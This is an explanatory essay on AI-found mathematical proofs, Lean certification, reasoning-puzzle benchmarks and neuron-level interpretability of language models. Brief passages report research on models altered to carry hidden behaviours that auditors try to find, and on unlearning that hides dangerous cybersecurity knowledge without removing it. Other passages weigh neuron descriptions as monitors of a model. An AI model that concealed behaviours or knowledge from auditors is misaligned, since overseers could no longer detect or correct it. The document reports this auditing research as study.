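One can treat the grid's points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *i* is the square root of −1. A direction of length 1 is then a number with absolute value 1, such as (3 + 4*i*)/5. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with number fields, which extend the fractions by adding roots of equations. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how this produces more directions.

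Among the Gaussian integers, 5 splits into one pair of mirror-image factors, 2 + *i* and 2 − *i*. In a suitable larger field, a prime such as 101 splits into *f* pairs, and *f* grows with the field. If one takes *k* factors from each pair, there are *k* + 1 ways to mix the two kinds, so there are (*k* + 1)^*f* combinations overall. The field sorts these into at most *h* classes, where *h* is called the class number. Some class must therefore contain at least the average number of combinations, and comparing one member of that class with each of the others produces numbers with absolute value 1:

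*number of unit directions ≥ (k + 1)^f ÷ h*

The next step turns the field into points. Each number in the field has *f* complex coordinates. The construction takes the numbers with a fixed denominator whose coordinates all stay within some bound, and plots one coordinate of each. Moving a point in one of the unit directions gives another plotted point exactly 1 away, unless the original point was too near the boundary. The fields are CM fields, in which a number that has absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. A single move therefore shifts every coordinate by a distance of 1, so it can't take a point far out of bounds.

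For suitable fixed numbers *A* and *B*, there are at most *B*^*f* points and at least ½ × *A*^*f* pairs. If *A* is larger than *B*, the number of pairs grows like the number of points raised to a power above 1:

*power = log A ÷ log B*

This would fail if *h* grew too quickly. A theory from the 1960s by Golod and Shafarevich gives infinite towers of fields in which *h* grows no faster than a fixed number to the power *f*, so a large enough *k* outweighs that growth.

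Mathematicians had used such towers before, for instance to build codes and to pack spheres. Alon and colleagues say that letting the field grow without limit is a new ingredient of the proof. They also found the original proof more complicated than necessary. The model used many primes, but Sawin noticed after reading the proof that one was enough.

### The published record of the discovery

OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result. Alon and colleagues write in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, another OpenAI model.

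Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. The document, OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, describes itself as a "rewritten summary", which two experts produced with Codex.

The summary begins with a search for loopholes in the wording of the problem, followed by a series of attempted constructions. Combining many unrelated directions gives only about ½ × *n* log₂ *n* pairs, which is worse than the grid. Roots of unity, the evenly spaced points on a circle, also fall short. CM fields, the type used in the finished proof, appear too, but one simple way of using them is rejected because it yields too few directions.

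Several pages later, the summary says that the best arrangements can always have algebraic coordinates, perhaps enormously complex ones, and suggests that this complexity could be a source of counterexamples. "Number fields deserve a closer look," it continues. From then on it allows denominators, which avoids the earlier obstacle. It also says that a larger field might lose as much as it gains, the difficulty that the towers resolve.

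The summary is a plausible account of a discovery and much more informative than the proof alone. But rewriting can remove repetition and make a lucky step look like a natural one. Outside researchers also cannot test the summary by changing a sentence and letting the model continue, as others have done with chains of thought from open models. OpenAI could test whether the remark about number fields mattered by restarting the model a hundred times from just before that remark and counting how often it still finds the proof. The company did measure how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computing, but those results do not show how the models solve it.

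Even the original text might not settle such questions. The model built its towers in steps of three, although steps of two are slightly simpler to write down. Alon and colleagues call the reason "unclear". They found one line in the chain of thought about "nuisances" that steps of two might bring and steps of three avoid, but it doesn't show what the nuisances were or whether they affected the choice.

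Other explanations of the model's success are guesses by outsiders. In *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem*, from the Mathematical Association of America, a mathematician who once wrote a paper with Erdős argues that the model used ideas people had already explored. He thinks its contribution was to assume that Erdős was wrong and keep working until a known approach succeeded. Persistence probably mattered, since most experts believed the conjecture and had less reason to look for a counterexample. But the summary shows that the model also tried to prove Erdős right, so assuming he was wrong can't be the whole explanation. The number theorist Arul Shankar, another of the nine, sees evidence of "original ingenious ideas". The two views can be reconciled, because most of the pieces were in the literature but nobody had put them together for this purpose. Kambhampati's idea of approximate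 retrieval could therefore at most explain where the pieces came from.

Mathematicians notice unexplained effects in other systems too. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that it seemed to work better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", and adds, "We don't know why."

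A mechanistic explanation of the unit distance proof would have to identify the internal states that led the model to number fields, and show that changing those states leads it to a different approach. Outsiders can't attempt this because OpenAI used an internal model. The task would also be far larger than tracing how Claude works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average October result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

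### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians can be certain of a theorem without knowing any of this. They increasingly rely on Lean, a programming language in which a proof is code and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

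The certification rests on four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers accepted the result, including two that have been proved never to accept a false result, assuming set theory is sound. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules of code, all of which compiled. One independent checker checked the whole proof in less than half an hour.

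People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend and that any outside results are sound. *Beyond the Library*, a 2026 paper on translating research mathematics into Lean, turns the unit distance proof into 14,831 lines of code but takes two older results about towers of fields as given. Its researchers compared both results with the original sources by hand.

The kernel works only on the finished steps. It would accept the same file from a model that had a deep idea, from one that had tried millions of steps at random, or from a person who had copied it. A certificate therefore can't be evidence about how a model reasons. It doesn't guarantee that people understand the proof, either:

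| Result | Evidence that it is true | Do people follow the argument? | Record of the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (disproved) | Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof; Lean code covers all but two older results | Yes | Rewritten summary |
| Unique Games Conjecture (proved) | Lean certificate | Apparently nobody did on the day after its release | OpenAI summarised the reasoning for only 10 of the 372 results it released together |
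| Riemann hypothesis (proved) | Lean code and several independent checkers | No readable version at its release | Alpöge's account of his work with Claude |

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, told her husband, Aaronson, that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She said the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information that resembles neither of the two usual ones. When she wanted two basic properties of one component, OpenAI's model Astra had to assemble them from claims scattered across the paper.

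The Riemann proof is even harder to read. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge described steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. This proof is therefore evidence of what Claude can do with an expert guiding it, whereas a model produced the unit distance proof without such guidance.

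Once people understand a proof, they can build on it without knowing anything about the model. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that Thomas Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used similar techniques on another Erdős problem, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom said knowing that something might be possible makes people willing to try harder.

### Discs, pegs and collapsing scores

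Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models on simple puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of different-sized discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

To move *n* discs, one moves all but the largest out of the way, then the largest, then the others back on top. This means doing the shorter puzzle twice, plus one move, so:

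*moves needed = 2^n − 1*

Ten discs need 1,023 moves, and 15 need 32,767. Critics of the paper replied that a model may fail because it has no room to write the answer. During most of its training, R1-Zero could write at most 32,768 tokens, which is just over one token per move for 15 discs. Critics also pointed out that some of Apple's puzzles had no solution. If the grader marks every answer to such a puzzle wrong, it penalises a model for correctly saying that the puzzle is impossible.

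Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for long answers gives another reason for caution about the word "collapse". If a model gets each move right with a fixed probability, its chance of a perfect list is as follows:

| Discs | Moves | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 4% |

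Both models' scores collapse even though neither gets worse at choosing a move, so a collapsing score doesn't show that a model has lost track of the procedure or never had it.

The objections don't fully remove the problem. A program of a few lines can list all 32,767 moves without a mistake, so a model that errs once every thousand moves isn't executing the procedure as a computer would. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that he wants an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning. The magazine also mentions evidence that models reasoned unreliably even when they had the right algorithm and enough computing budget, which neither a lack of space nor impossible puzzles would explain.

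Bubeck calls Apple's results "wrong". He attributes them to a training quirk in obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Anyone with access to these models can test that claim. If he is right, Apple's paper shows a limitation of one generation of models, not of the technology. But higher scores on Apple's puzzles wouldn't show why the newer models had improved. They might follow the procedure more reliably, or they might have been trained on more puzzles of this kind. Testing them on a new puzzle with unfamiliar rules and the same number of moves could distinguish between these explanations.

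Models can prove theorems and still fail at simple puzzles partly because success is counted differently. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the October release covers 372 of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model, or roughly 9%. In research, one success is valuable however many failures came before it, whereas a puzzle test averages over all attempts. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases with one general argument, but the list of moves for a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi can't be shortened.

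### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also get a high score without doing what the test was supposed to measure. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models did very well on a carefully designed set of visual puzzles that resemble analogies, but partly by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

Suppose each puzzle shows several coloured shapes, and the right answer is to keep the largest. If the largest shape is also the only red one in every puzzle, a model that always keeps the red shape gets full marks. The two rules give different answers only when the largest shape is not the red one. The training examples for small transformers that learned to turn statements into questions were ambiguous in the same way, and some of the models learned the wrong rule perfectly.

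Mitchell concludes from such cases that a model should be right "for the right reason" so that people can trust it, as she told Quanta Magazine. She doesn't limit this to fields where people can verify the answers. Bubeck says that OpenAI wants to build models that solve important problems, and that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than to qualify each success with a theory of how they did it.

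For the Riemann hypothesis, Bubeck's position is hard to dispute, because nothing researchers could discover inside Claude would make the theorem more certain. Mitchell partly agrees. When asked how much the internal process matters, she said that it depends, and gave the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. Nobody knows which statistical associations it uses, but they seem to work.

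Her concern applies when nobody checks the answer. If a model summarises a patient's records using a shortcut that fails for rare diseases, its average score may still be excellent, and the doctor has no proof checker to reject the bad summary. Mathematics is only partly exempt. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. By 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Readers need some other reason to trust an uncertified proof, and Moshkovitz's experience suggests that reading one may take a long time.

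Researchers can sometimes check whether a model is right for the right reason without looking inside it. If they suspect the shortcut about red shapes, they can draw a puzzle with a large blue one and see what the model does. Shortcuts that nobody has thought of are harder to catch, because nobody will write a test for them. One of the better arguments for examining a model's internals is that it might reveal those shortcuts.

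## Reading the individual neurons of a whole model

To find a shortcut that nobody has thought of, researchers would have to read a whole model, not just the parts behind a behaviour they already know about. The earlier cases covered only a small part of a model. Feucht and colleagues traced much of Llama 3.1's addition to 28 neurons in one layer, but the 8-billion-weight version has 458,752 neurons. In October 2026 a researcher at Goodfire argued that people can read most neurons in modern language models one at a time. Critics replied that we still understand almost nothing about how the best models work.

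### How two neurons can hold three concepts

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known example in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are like this, a researcher learns very little from seeing that one is active.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular pattern of activity across several neurons. There can't be more exactly perpendicular directions than neurons, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The network can use these as long as few concepts are active at once.

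The smallest example has two neurons and three concepts, with directions 120° apart:

*A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)*

To read off a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that concept's direction, adds the two products, and sets any negative total to zero.

| Active concepts | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
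|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a single active concept perfectly and two at half strength each, but three cancel out. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three concepts and the second to B and C. In a larger network with 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√768, or 4%, so a few active concepts barely interfere with one another.

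The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation of it. A network with two neurons and only two concepts could represent the concepts as directions at 45° to the neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

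### What learned dictionaries lose

If superposition is right, neurons are the wrong units, and researchers first have to find the directions. This is why much of the field turned to learned dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders. Training a dictionary means making this sum as small as possible:

*error of the rebuilt vector + penalty × total strength of the active entries*

Without the penalty, the dictionary could use thousands of entries at once, and few of them would mean anything. A higher penalty leaves fewer active entries but makes the rebuilt vector less accurate. Any explanation based on the dictionary omits the parts of the vector that the dictionary fails to rebuild.

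*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. The GPT-4 test that Sharkey and colleagues describe gave a similar result. Both results are for a single autoencoder at one layer, but studying a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers.

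Bushnaq also explained why people overlook the problem. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model take the most computing power. A dictionary could miss most of a model's concepts and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Neel Nanda agreed in a reply but noted that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into computing power.

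Even with a perfect dictionary, a model's weights would be hard to interpret, according to Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Concepts influence one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer numbers than there are concepts. As a result, when researchers multiply out the weights to see how strongly one concept affects another, they also get connections that are useless or even harmful to the model, which Turner and colleagues call interference weights. Anthropic's researchers had already found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between concepts that were never active together in millions of tokens. Someone who read the weights like a program would mistake such connections for part of the mechanism.

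### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

Nick Cammarata helped develop methods for studying individual neurons at OpenAI, and for years he was pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. He reversed that view in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, where he argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition. He calls the essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis.

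He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. If so, a V shape alone should activate the neuron, and cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the shape should not.

The second piece of evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He also says that this was the only such circuit he saw and that he knows of no other published example. If he is right, a large research programme relied partly on a single misread case, although researchers also had theoretical reasons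 to expect superposition.

His new experiments are better evidence than these rereadings. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. After retraining, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the retrained layer should have been hard to interpret too.

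He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will combine more unrelated concepts in each neuron. Cammarata reports that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts instead. One neuron handled many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This is a good test because the two explanations predict different results, though it depends on people's judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

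*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, another image network. It finds that AlexNet's neurons are harder to interpret than its principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most, and give a less complete account of the network. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute this result to its architecture, but that reply would be more convincing if someone ran the same comparison on his improved networks.

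Some neurons in modern networks look polysemantic for reasons other than a common shape or a training fault. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new functions related to its earlier ones as it develops. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think it combined two unrelated things.

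An obvious weakness of this idea is that people can connect almost any two things by a chain of associations. It is more convincing when a researcher has watched the neuron acquire its functions in that order during training, as Cammarata says he has.

### Two poles per neuron

Like Llama's neurons, those of many other recent models multiply two readings of the residual stream, after a function called SiLU has changed the first one:

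*activity = SiLU(gate reading) × second reading, where SiLU(x) = x ÷ (1 + e^(−x))*

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and never goes below about −0.28, so the gate is open when its reading is clearly positive and nearly closed when it is negative. The neuron's activity can have either sign:

| Gate reading | Second reading | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
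| −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 |

The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by this activity and adds the result to the stream, so negative activity subtracts the vector. Positive and negative activity can serve different purposes, so Cammarata counts them separately as the neuron's two poles.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor, related uses. About 7% combine two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

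Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2023 Anthropic had people rate neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, because the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards all differed, so we can't tell how much of the increase to 90% comes from each.

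Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the exact figure. He writes that he had removed it, but early readers wanted a rough number. The figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one treats as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active in stories about other voyages and steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated functions, until he noticed that it was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

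### Tests on a model with 35 billion weights

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The selected experts contain 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly active neurons in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

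By Bushnaq's reasoning, even a small increase in loss can be equivalent to losing much of the computing power used in training. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's loss is 2.0, that no model can get below 1.7, and that ten times as much computing power removes 30% of the loss above this floor. An increase of 2.9% would then be equivalent to training the model with about a third of the computing power. That loss of two thirds would still be much less than the 90% or more that Bushnaq estimated for one dictionary at one layer, even though this test affected all the layers at once.

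The loss is also an average over ordinary text, so damage to particular abilities may not show up in it. Tigges and colleagues had to restore the model's reasoning with what they call double-negative activations. These are presumably cases like the last row of the table above, where two negative readings produce a weak positive activity. A rule that keeps only the strongest activity would tend to discard them. Because some weak activity matters, at least for reasoning, it is harder to treat everything outside the top 8% as noise.

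To find out what a neuron does, the researchers looked beyond the texts that activate it and traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. One neuron deals mainly with Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes, possibly because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but argue that the modes are few enough for people to list.

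AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. In one test, another model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because most random text is unrelated to what a given neuron responds to, such as Colorado. A description that left out half of a neuron's functions could also score fairly well if the other half were more common.

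The figure would mean less for someone using descriptions to monitor a model. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 real cases but also raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

A more demanding test replaced a neuron's activity with token-by-token predictions based only on the neuron's description. Where the neuron is highly active, this undid 73% of the damage from removing it that the researchers thought could be undone. The agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something general, because descriptions that only summarised known examples probably wouldn't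 allow it.

All these results are best when a neuron's activity is strong. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activity is in its top or bottom 3%, and that the descriptions also fit most precisely in those cases.

Other groups had reached similar conclusions before Goodfire's essay argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computation requires no more neurons than dictionary features, and used this to trace circuits made of neurons.

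### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most older work labelled neurons by the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead used the Jacobian lens to turn each neuron's output vector into words. They did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John" through its negative pole. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

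Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. This answers part of the old objection to neurons, but it depends on what counts as a concept. For example, the John who wrote a Gospel and the John in the name of a hacking tool have little in common besides the name, and later parts of the model still have to distinguish them. The lens could also miss a second concept that has no short name.

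They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A researcher reading a whole model therefore doesn't need a separate vocabulary for each layer.

The third objection was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A fact can be spread over dozens of neurons without being hidden, as long as each neuron makes sense. In superposition, we would learn little from the individual neurons.

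A neuron's output still has to pass through the residual stream. Linsefors (2026) suggests in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that compression happens in the stream and not among the neurons. The small transformer in the first section had 36,864 neurons but only 768 numbers in its stream, or one for every 48 neurons, so the stream has a far greater need for compression. Linsefors also argues that superposition in both places would create too much noise, and that a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts found fewer parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If she is right, Cammarata's claim about neurons and Turner and colleagues' concern about interference could both be correct.

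*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports some practical results. Neurons selected for their meaning, either by the researchers or by an AI agent, generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models.

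The same study examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and reading the neurons helped show how. Testing only the models' answers could easily have missed this.

### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons a model needs in only one model. A group that calls itself inneratom-ai extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. These were the results for the four families of ordinary models, the ones without experts:

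| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed grew as well:

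*36 × 21.5 ÷ 37.9 ≈ 20*

Larger models therefore need a smaller percentage of their neurons at each token, but there are still more neurons to read. If nobody understood 3% of the needed neurons in the largest Gemma model, as Cammarata's estimate for Qwen would suggest, about 8,600 neurons would be unexplained at every token.

The group also found reasons to doubt the 7.8% figure. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Goodfire's model has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If its neurons are counted too, they kept about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12%, still a small share, to stay within the same loss.

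A second doubt is that the neurons in experts may respond strongly to few kinds of token only because the router sends each expert a narrow range of tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

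The study counts how many neurons a model needs and doesn't examine what they mean, so despite its title, it doesn't contradict the claim that 90% of poles have one main job. The group says it will test that claim in a separate labelling study.

### Why estimates range from 0.01% to 90%

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. He also wrote that Cammarata's essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the overall picture. *Media Monitor* reports all three views.

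Cammarata and Hilton measure different things. Cammarata's 90% is the share of poles for which someone can name a main job. A name like "*Titanic* neuron" describes the behaviour of one component by identifying when it is active. Hilton's figure is about inner workings, including how the components produce an answer together. Researchers can label every part of a mechanism and still not know how it works. For instance, the 28 addition neurons in Llama have clear roles, but Feucht and colleagues only partly explained how the neurons combine two numbers.

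Counting connections instead of neurons shows how a figure as low as 0.01% might arise. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, and each neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer. The number of pairs is:

*14,336² × (32 × 31 ÷ 2) ≈ 102 billion*

A researcher who had explained ten million of these connections would have explained about 0.01% of them, even with a perfect label for every neuron. Hilton may have reached his estimate another way. The percentage is too pessimistic as a measure of understanding, since many connections probably do nothing useful. But nobody can yet list which ones matter, so we don't know how many need explaining.

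The two estimates also refer to different models. Cammarata's figure comes from an open model that anyone can examine, while outsiders can't check the neurons of the leading companies' best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that we don't know whether the methods work on companies' secret architectures, but expects at least part of the work to carry over. The writer also recalls that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description based on the texts that most activate a neuron may be accurate for ordinary text but fail in such situations.

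Potts's criticism was fairer in October than it is now. The essay offered preliminary audits and a few striking examples, but the November papers tested some of its claims by removing neurons and predicting their activity. Nanda's view is compatible with these results, because several groups had already found that neurons were more useful than people thought. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, that the approach isn't a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

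The last of these questions is probably the most important for reasoning. In the Dallas example, we could learn from a list of correctly labelled neurons that Texas and a request for a capital were both present, but not that Claude combined them.

Money is also at stake. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. This makes replication by people outside the company more valuable, though it isn't evidence against the results.

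### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

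Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even intervention-based methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Luck is one reason. If an unrelated neuron has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing to match a given concept, about 459 of Llama's 458,752 neurons will appear to match it by accident. Another reason is that text has a lot of structure, and a random network preserves some of it, so its neurons still receive different inputs for "Paris" and "spider". One neuron may respond most strongly to texts about Paris. The label "Paris" would then correctly describe its inputs, even though the neuron didn't learn this response in training and the network doesn't use it.

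The obvious control is to repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If descriptions predict a neuron's activity with 95% accuracy in the trained model and 90% in the untrained one, most of that accuracy comes from the text and the method. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and compare it with explicit alternative accounts of what the network might be computing. They point out that the data may not single out one explanation.

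Some neuron tests are harder to pass by accident than others. An untrained network predicts text poorly, so removing a neuron can't make its predictions much worse, and a simulated neuron has little to restore. The 73% recovery is therefore better evidence than the 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions in the same model, which is the right control for the claim that neurons are special units. Testing an untrained network would show whether the method finds meaning where there is none.

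The 90% estimate needs a separate control because it depends on what people regard as related. Researchers could mix the texts that activate two randomly chosen neurons and show them to labellers as if they came from one neuron. If the labellers often found one main job for these mixtures too, the estimate would partly reflect how good people are at finding connections.
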